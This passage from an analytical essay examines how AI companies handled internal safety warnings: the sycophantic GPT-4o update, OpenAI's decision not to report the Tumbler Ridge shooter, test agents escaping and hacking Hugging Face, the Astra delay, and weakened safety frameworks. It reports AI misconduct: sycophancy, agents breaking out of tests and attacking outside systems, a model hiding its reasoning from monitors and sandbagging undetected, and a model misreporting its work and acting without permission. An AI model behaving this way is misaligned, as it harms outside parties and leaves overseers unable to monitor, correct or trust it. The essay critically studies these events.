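The case is now old enough to be weak evidence of Google's present conduct. Two employees said ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most products at the time, so a team that expected an unwelcome answer could often skip the review. Google has since adopted its Frontier Safety Framework, but that policy covers severe dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and bad diving advice would probably not reach any of its thresholds.

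### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week after the launch, the company published a longer explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in which it was unusually frank about how it decided to release the update.

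OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Automated tests measured its skills and general behaviour. Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also judged the model by talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, in an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one.

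The automated tests and the A/B test looked good, but some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. None of the hands-on testers named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It chose to launch the update because the users who had tried the model liked it.

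Willison (2025) wrote that OpenAI had let its automated tests and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks". That is fair in the ordinary sense of "overrule", although it was people who overruled the testers, because of the test results. By the stricter definition, the testers hadn't given a warning, since nobody had said that the update might hurt anyone. OpenAI knew of a vague concern and had the power to act on it, but went ahead with the update.

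The A/B test served as a second opinion, but it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. A/B tests at OpenAI counted, among other things, how often users gave a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. The update had added the same kind of feedback to the model's training as one of the signals that determined which responses it learned to produce. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A model that had learned to please users then got good ratings from them in the test.

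By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call".

The company made that judgement after a public embarrassment, so outcome bias might have influenced it. But the decision looks poor even given what OpenAI knew at the time. Users already had a version that worked, and OpenAI hasn't mentioned any deadline for replacing it, so waiting a few days to find out what the testers had noticed would have done little harm. The best argument for launching is that testers may often feel uneasy about updates that turn out fine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in less than a year, and it would be useful to know how many of the others had also made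 a tester uneasy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. It also said it would sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and would announce small updates along with their known limitations. Under the new rule, a tester's unease can be enough to stop a launch, though someone still has to decide how much unease that takes.

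### Tumbler Ridge

The next case did not involve a launch. On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

She had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police.

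Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who made that decision. The Decoder reports that management did. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, adds that some employees thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. Fortune (2026) reports that the dozen employees debated alerting the authorities and decided against it themselves. If so, nobody overruled the employees as a group, though a majority of them may have overruled a minority.

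Survivors and families suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). They say that OpenAI's leaders refused the advice. The government of British Columbia makes a similar allegation in its own lawsuit. No court has tested these claims (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

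Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February. She said reviewers had considered whether to ban the account and whether to refer it to the police, and that they "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold" (O'Leary, 2026). She didn't mention any recommendation to report the account or any disagreement among the staff.

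On the evidence so far, OpenAI's leaders appear to have overruled a warning. Some employees seem to have raised a concern and recommended an action, and the leaders seem to have heard them. The leaders could have acted on the warning with a telephone call. The main doubt is whether OpenAI's threshold was a real answer to it.

### Was the threshold a good reason?

OpenAI had a rule before the case arose, which counts in its favour. It was supposed to tell the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Standard reports that OpenAI's reason was that alerting them more widely could cause unintended harm, which is a serious concern. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, said that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist planning a fictional murder from a person planning a real one (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler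 Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*). Barez thinks that a credible threat shows up only in a pattern of behaviour over several sessions. In this case, people had read several days of messages.

Others worry about how more reporting would affect everyone else. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, warned that monitoring software could unfairly flag members of minority groups. People who fear that a chatbot will pass on their thoughts may also stop using it for mental health support. The law professor Michael Geist objected to the rush towards more reporting within weeks of the shooting. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argued for more openness from the companies instead.

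The decision rule from the factory case can be adapted to this choice. Calling the police prevents a shooting only if they find the person and intervene, so the chance that they succeed, *q*, has to be included. Reporting is then worthwhile on average when

*p* > *C* / (*q* × *L*).

Suppose that a shooting kills eight people, that each life is worth $1 million, and that the police would prevent one in four of the shootings they hear about in advance. Suppose also that a mistaken report does $10,000 worth of harm, mostly to the person the police visit. It would then be right to report anyone with more than a one in 200 chance of carrying out an attack. These figures are invented, and they leave out the harm to other users who stop confiding in the chatbot, which could be large if the company reported thousands of people. Even so, the "credible and imminent" standard appears to require a much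 higher probability than one in 200.

The weakest part of the rule is its requirement that harm be imminent. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a person may be about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, the means and the timing. The lack of a stated date is poor evidence that nothing will happen. Khan's warning at Rana Plaza did not say when the building would collapse, so it might have failed such a test too.

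O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the June account to the police. Work on those criteria had begun "several months ago", which suggests that some of the change came before the shooting. Her letter doesn't mention a review of the accounts the company had banned under the old rule. Such a review would have been an obvious chance to catch the mistake, although it's unclear whether the criteria in force just before the shooting would have covered this account.

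The ban dealt with a customer who had broken OpenAI's rules, but did nothing to protect the people she might hurt. It also failed to keep her off ChatGPT, because she opened a second account. The company's system for detecting people who return after a ban missed that account until her name became public.

### Why the company didn't call

OpenAI had no release date to protect when it considered this account, so production pressure in the usual sense can't explain the decision. In 30 complaints filed on 2 September, the plaintiffs allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overrode the safety investigators to protect the company's image. They name the team's head, Chris Lehane, and say that Altman approved the decision.

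Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called the claim that Lehane took part "absolutely false", according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played any part. His quoted statement doesn't deny that the investigators recommended a referral. But the complaint that Bond quotes makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they suspect but can't yet prove.

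The strict rule is the more likely explanation. It explains the decision without assuming that anyone acted in bad faith, and OpenAI later loosened the criteria, which suggests that they were too narrow. If that's right, a company can overrule a serious warning just because it doesn't fit the form that the company's rules require, even without a launch deadline.

In an April letter to the people of Tumbler Ridge, Altman wrote, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). An apology after a massacre is weak evidence about whether the decision was reasonable eight months earlier. O'Leary's statement that the company would now report the account is better evidence that the old rule was wrong.

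The families' complaints allege more than a failure to call the police. The complaint on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old catastrophically injured in the attack, alleges that OpenAI built GPT-4o to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts. The alleged behavior resembles the fault in the April 2025 update. But OpenAI had withdrawn that version more than a month before the messages its system flagged, so the claim has to rest on the model's general design.

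OpenAI is fighting the cases on the law as well as the facts. On 18 November it asked a federal judge in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that the American constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as it does books and video games, and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, had cited a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, McIntyre reports. Bryan Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, also thinks current law makes it difficult to hold the company liable, Kitson notes. A ruling for OpenAI on these legal arguments would not settle whether its leaders overruled a warning, because doing so can be legal.

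On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep all of the chat logs secret. She ordered their release on 8 December with narrow redactions, and the parties will discuss how to seal the passages about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Some of the logs' contents have already leaked. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT called an ammunition device the shooter had 3D-printed "super cute" and later suggested improvements. A fair test would use only what the reviewers could see in June 2025, because anyone reading the logs now knows about the shooting and may also be reading messages from the second account, which the reviewers couldn't have seen. Even then, the logs won't show who turned down the recommendation, if anyone did. To find that out, the plaintiffs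 will probably need internal messages or sworn testimony, and they are unlikely to get much of either if the judge dismisses the cases.

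## AI launches delayed, limited or dropped after a warning

AI companies' best evidence that warnings can stop a launch is that they held back several products in 2026. OpenAI delayed one model by some weeks, cancelled another shortly before its launch, and reportedly shelved a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. Anthropic withheld a model with exceptional hacking skills from the general public.

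A delay that follows a warning may have another cause, though. Officials closed Razzaq Plaza on thin evidence, for instance, because Rana Plaza had just collapsed. A warning fully explains a delay only if the company would have stopped even with no harm, publicity or business reason to do so.

### The warnings before the July breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could attack software. The models worked as *agents*, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Hundreds of agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They also hacked four other services that OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes the breach as serious but its immediate consequences as limited.

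OpenAI took about a week to find evidence that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe. It found the evidence on 20 July (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Two employees had emailed top executives months earlier to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. This account comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story in Business Standard that is partly based on the messages.

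Some people who knew about the tests also told the Financial Times that OpenAI had been warned its training methods could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident", according to the opening of the story on OODA Loop. The breach frightened staff involved in testing and security but did not surprise them.

The executives probably overruled the two employees. The executives knew of the concern and could have acted on it, and the release date they cited did not address a complaint about monitoring. The main doubt is what the emails said, since the story only paraphrases them. The employees may not have warned of harm to anyone outside the company or asked for a particular step. The evidence of production pressure is stronger than for Bard or GPT-4o, because the executives gave the schedule as their reason at the time.

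The employees had also worried about the right thing. OpenAI had software that monitored a model's written reasoning, known as its *chain of thought*, for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that this software did not run on these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because the investigators had improved their monitoring knowing what had happened.

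OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, according to Yang (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story on DoNews. Employees told the newspaper that the president, Greg Brockman, and the head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions, and Altman was not closely involved.

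Another team's finding never reached the right people as a warning. In late May the team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an improvised message board and using the internet without permission. On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded an internal system, but the leaders handling it didn't know about the message board. Security staff repaired the faults they had found, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had internet access again.

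The episode most resembles Savar in that people stopped work when something broke and restarted before anyone understood what was wrong. OpenAI's staff had made some repairs before restarting, whereas nobody at Rana Plaza is known to have worked on the pillars.

### What OpenAI stopped, and for how long

After the breach OpenAI halted several kinds of work, much of it *reinforcement learning*, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. On 7 August the company gave a second reason for caution, which was that its next model, Astra, had done so well in early tests that OpenAI could not rule out the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

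OpenAI gave most of the dates in two posts, one on 18 August and the other, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September.

| Work | Stopped or slowed | Resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use the internet | Immediately after the breach | Case by case, with many still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | After the breach | Two weeks later, on a smaller scale |
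| A large training run for future versions of Astra | After the breach | 28 August |
| Astra's development and release | Slowed further from 7 August | Launched on 3 September |
| Some smaller experimental training | Not stated | Still on hold on 1 September |

Astra came out 27 days after OpenAI announced the slowdown. The company said the delay was several weeks, but the planned launch date had been unclear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so outsiders can't verify the length of the delay. OpenAI wrote that the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

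Before restarting, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and reduced their internet access. It also extended the monitoring to all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. (Sol was the best model then on sale, and some of the agents in the breach ran on it.) From 7 August, the company monitored every use of Astra with tools. These measures addressed roughly what the two employees had been worried about, and came months after their emails.

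The company ran new tests on Astra. One imitated the conditions of the breach by giving a model extremely hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. Another test measured how often the models refused when users tried to trick them into helping with forbidden hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent for Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past Astra, though OpenAI had other software to catch some of those. At launch, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

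These improvements are large, and more than a company would make for show. But a test modelled on the last accident is more likely to catch a repeat of it than a different kind of accident. OpenAI itself wrote that future incidents may not resemble this one.

### Objections to the launch

On the day it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed.

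OpenAI had seen these results mainly when it told the model to hide, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in ordinary tests. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Gonzales (2026) called this an uncomfortable tradeoff because the model seemed better behaved but was harder to check.

The tradeoff is worse because OpenAI's main remedy for the breach was to read more of its models' reasoning. OpenAI expanded this monitoring in August, then in September released a model on which it worked less well. The remedy doesn't depend entirely on reading the reasoning, since the software also examines a model's internal activity and actions.

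Some critics objected to how OpenAI had built Astra. Lovely (2026), in *The AI Race Was Already Out of Control*, cites a report in The Information that the company used a technique that made the model more capable but less understandable. Ryan Greenblatt, one of three outside researchers who investigated the breach, wrote that this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". (Lovely also writes that Astra agents took part in the events of July. OpenAI denies this and mainly blames a research model that it never meant to release.)

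A few weeks of extra safeguards could not satisfy Greenblatt, because he objected to the design and a delay would not change it. His objection also rests partly on a prediction of what will happen if other companies copy the technique, so tests of Astra alone can't show whether he is right. OpenAI acted on the warning about hacking, for which it had a threshold and a list of remedies, but launched despite the warning about the design.

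### Was it the warning that delayed Astra?

OpenAI appears to have handled its case well. Its staff tested the Astra model before launch, and the result triggered a written rule requiring safeguards before work could continue at full speed. The company acted simply because it could not rule out the danger, as a cautious organisation should. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* suggests this may be the first public example of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability.

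The test result alone seems unlikely to have prompted the slowdown without outside pressure. OpenAI announced the slowdown 17 days after admitting that its agents had attacked another company. By then, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had described growing calls for disclosure. Members of Congress had introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", according to a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. The White House was working out how to review new models before release, and OpenAI told officials about the delay.

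By August, OpenAI also risked losing more researchers if it went ahead. Several senior people had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more would have gone without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The two emails allow a rough comparison. Some months before the breach, employees raised a concern about tests, and executives prioritized the release date. After the breach, the same company stopped training for two weeks and delayed a release. The concern was about the same subject both times, and the big difference was that by the second time the harm had happened.

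The comparison is imperfect because the breach was evidence of the risk as well as an embarrassment. Before July an executive could have thought an escape unlikely, but nobody could after the breach, and any sensible estimate of *p*, the chance of disaster, had to rise. A company that learns from an accident is behaving better than one that only worries about its image, but the two look much the same from the outside.

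OpenAI may also have applied its rule late. After the breach, one expert told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading of the framework, the models involved had already met the Critical standard. OpenAI did not directly say whether they had. The wording is open to interpretation, since the standard requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels". If the expert is right, OpenAI had a Critical model some weeks before it recognised one, and should have introduced the safeguards it put around Astra sooner.

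The pause carried a commercial risk because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic and preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at about $1 trillion, according to CTech. Anthropic had said days earlier that it had no need to pause if it followed its own safeguards, so OpenAI slowed down without any sign that its rival would too. Helen Toner, the former director, called the pause a positive sign. She had been much harsher about the breach, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the companies were moving too fast to do things well.

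Harm probably caused the training pause, and OpenAI hardly disputes this. The test result helped cause Astra's delay, though in the spring it probably wouldn't have been enough by itself to delay it.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned in the autumn. He described the company's method as trial and error, which "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He said the failures were growing as the systems became more capable.

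### GPT-6.1 Astra

The best example from OpenAI is its decision at the end of September to scrap a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to launch it within days or weeks, until researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

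Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed by the model, and there was no public outcry about it. Staff gave a specific warning that reached people who could act.

However, OpenAI gave up fairly little by cancelling. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and OpenAI had released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Customers already had other new models to use. The faults would also have hurt sales, because few companies want to pay for an agent that misreports its own work.

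The small loss from waiting can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI would also have lost little by holding back the GPT-4o update of April 2025, and it launched that anyway. This time the findings were clearer, the model was more powerful, and the breach was recent. OpenAI had also promised after the GPT-4o affair to let bad behaviour block a launch, and it seems to have kept that promise here.

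News of the cancellation came out a day before the New York Times story about the two emails. Newspapers normally ask for comment in advance, so OpenAI may have known the story was coming. That could explain when it spoke about the cancellation, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a finished model.

*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers said they were dismissed for being outspoken about safety.

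### Adult mode

Some of OpenAI's outside advisers opposed its plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, known as *adult mode*, according to press reports. Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, also opposed it, and the company dismissed her before the feature was ready. OpenAI said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to the radio station KFGO's summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. OpenAI later postponed adult mode and has reportedly shelved it.

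The critics got the result they wanted, but it's unclear whether they caused it. OpenAI at first kept working on the feature after hearing their objections. It also had reason to avoid erotica while preparing to sell shares to the public, and to move its engineers to other work while competing with Anthropic. Either reason could have ended the project without anyone changing their mind about the danger.

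Beiermeister's dismissal is also hard to interpret. If OpenAI's explanation is true, the dismissal is not evidence of how the company treats warnings. If OpenAI fired her because of her opposition, it punished an executive for advice it ended up following. Adult mode is therefore weak evidence for either side, and the fact that it never appeared does not by itself show that internal warnings worked.

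### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. In tests the model found critical flaws in internet infrastructure that programmers had missed for years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic restricted access to the first version, Claude Mythos Preview. In June it released a safer version, and Dianne Penn, one of its heads of product, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

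The original restriction is better evidence than the Astra delay in one respect. Anthropic acted on its own test results, three months before the breach at Hugging Face, and no known attack with Mythos had forced it to act. The later version is less clear evidence because, according to Platformer, the Trump administration made limits on hacking ability a condition of releasing such models, so Anthropic may not have had much choice by then.

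Restraint also benefited the company. The computer scientist and writer Newport noted that the Mythos release gave Anthropic a great deal of prestige in cybersecurity. A business can benefit from announcing that its product is too powerful for general sale, particularly if large organisations then want access. This doesn't make the danger any less real, and Anthropic presumably gave up some sales to ordinary customers. But its choice between safety and commercial interests was less stark than that of a factory owner with a late order.

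Limits on access can also hurt defenders. When the agents attacked Hugging Face, the company couldn't defend itself with the leading American models because those models' hacking abilities were restricted, so it had to use Chinese ones. In the decision rule, *C* includes the attacks that a withheld model might have helped to stop. A gradual release to trusted defenders solves part of this problem if the right defenders are on the list.

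A restricted launch also does not protect anyone from a model during testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test, and the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests after the company accidentally gave them an internet connection. A safety review that began only when someone proposed a launch date would have come too late in both cases.

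Anthropic's caution may have added to the pressure on OpenAI. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had adopted increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic to develop the best hacking skills. Anthropic is not to blame for how OpenAI ran its tests, but its announcement of what Mythos could do showed competitors abilities their own models lacked, and keeping the model from the public did not slow them down.

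Staff at both companies later warned more broadly, in November, that new internal models were becoming too powerful to use safely. They also accused managers of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*, The New Voice of Ukraine's summary of an Axios report. Holding back a public launch would address only part of the concern, because the companies already use these models internally.

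## Changing the safety rule instead of breaking it

A company with a written safety rule can go ahead without overruling anyone if it changes the rule first. If its safety framework no longer requires a halt when a bad test result comes in, managers can continue without breaking it. Savar municipality did much the same for Rana Plaza when it approved the extra floors Rana requested in 2008. The approval made the floors look lawful but did not strengthen the pillars.

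Some rules do need to change. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were mostly chatbots, and now they browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks alone. It matters most whether a company revised a rule because the rule was mistaken or because following it had become burdensome.

### Mistaken rules and costly rules

A company might change a safety rule because the rule is mistaken, meaning that it stops safe work, lets dangerous work through, or uses up effort that would reduce more risk elsewhere. It might also change a rule that works as intended but is costly, because it wants to continue work the rule would stop. In the decision rule *p* > *C* / *L*, a company that corrects a mistake has learned something about *p* or *L*, while one that drops a costly rule has seen *C* go up. A higher *C* can justify a somewhat larger risk. But companies write safety rules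 in advance because they expect pressure later, so pressure they could foresee is a poor reason to abandon one.

Timing is probably the most useful sign. A revision published long before any model nears the threshold is easier to trust than one published the week a model reaches it, particularly if the change helps the company launch a model soon. The published reasons should describe something the company has learned about the danger or the tests. Reasons about rivals or delay suggest that the rule had become inconvenient. Honest corrections should also tighten some rules and loosen others, because people writing rules under uncertainty will err in both directions.

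Anthropic's October 2024 revision does fairly well on these signs. Anthropic extended the time between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards. But it added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI research, so the revision both loosened and tightened the policy.

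None of these signs is proof. A company can publish whatever reasons it likes, and people often discover that a rule is bad when it gets in their way.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release only models with "a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below", meaning the score after safeguards were added. The April 2025 version replaced the scores with two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may now release a High model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

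Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, describe this as a move from a "medium" limit to a "high" one. This overstates the change, because the old rule also allowed OpenAI to release a very capable model if safeguards lowered its score enough.

The clause about rivals was a more important change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In the framework itself, OpenAI applies the clause to Critical models as well as High ones.

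Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the clause foreshadowed a race to the bottom. The last condition prevents the simplest kind of race, in which two companies take turns weakening their safeguards below each other's, because OpenAI must keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it is responding to. But the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

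No model near launch seems to have needed the clause, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an adjustment under it. A less prominent change looks worse. In 2023 OpenAI promised to test "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse". The Financial Times later found that it had tested such versions only for its older systems. The 2025 text mentions this kind of training only as an example, and only for models whose weights (the files needed to run them) OpenAI plans to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, complained that the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments".

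OpenAI published the new text days after the Financial Times story and a day before it launched o3. It had reportedly not been keeping the promise it relaxed, and people could have judged the o3 launch by that promise. OpenAI may have had a technical reason, since under the new framework it is still meant to test a version that almost never refuses dangerous requests, which could reveal much the same abilities with less work. But the company's announcement didn't mention the change.

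OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. An outside safety researcher told Fortune that the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before a launch. Miranda Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models came close to posing them.

Another part of the revision made the rule stricter. Under the 2023 version, a model reached the Critical level for hacking if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which hardly any imaginable model could do. The 2025 version requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out the Critical level, which it probably could have ruled out under the old wording.

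### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the early commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic recommended safeguards for the whole industry but added that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

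Two promises to delay remain, both for models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". It will also delay to match its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the risk. Neither promise applies if one careless rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

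In explaining the change, Anthropic said its thresholds had been much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. These are real problems with the rule, but Anthropic had been handling doubtful cases by adding the safeguards anyway, so they are a stronger reason to improve the thresholds than to drop the pause.

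The company had also hoped that governments would act once the dangers became clearer, but they had moved slowly. It feared that one company acting alone might find the safeguards for the highest danger levels "outright impossible" to put in place. It cited, for example, a RAND report that described the strongest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible". Under the old policy, the company was supposed to stop in that situation. The impossibility of the safeguards is a reason to drop the rule only if the company has decided not to stop, so this part of its explanation is really about what it would lose by stopping.

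An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

The timing is more favourable to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for it for about a year, so he can't have devised it to rescue a particular launch. He also pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He wrote that people had got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", and accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that.

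Anthropic announced Mythos less than two months later but kept it from the general public, so the new policy didn't lead to a hasty general release. Outsiders can't tell whether the old policy would have held Mythos back for longer, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher danger levels largely undefined.

In place of the pause, Anthropic now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress. One goal was to find more ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters than its paid outside testers do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. This work is useful, but if Anthropic misses a goal, the policy doesn't require it to hold back a model.

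The revision was partly a correction, but mostly a decision that keeping the old promise would require giving up too much. Anthropic more or less admitted this, and openly weakening the rule is better than quietly ignoring it when a launch is due.

### Four companies retreat

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, found the same pattern across the industry. Its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". A panel of seven experts gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and recommended that Anthropic and Google DeepMind reverse these changes.

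Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades are therefore opinions from people inclined to be strict, but anyone can check the finding about pauses against the companies' own policies. The finding describes Anthropic well, but OpenAI weakened its pledge without voiding it. OpenAI must still "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified strong enough safeguards.

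Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said companies now planned to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Anthropic's policy does allow for such a release, through the argument from marginal risk.

Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of a pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. The Future of Life Institute found that all three attached heavy conditions. For any of them to pause, several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. None committed to pausing first.

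### The argument that rivals will not wait

The companies' case for continuing has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one company pauses, the danger continues, because its rivals carry on.
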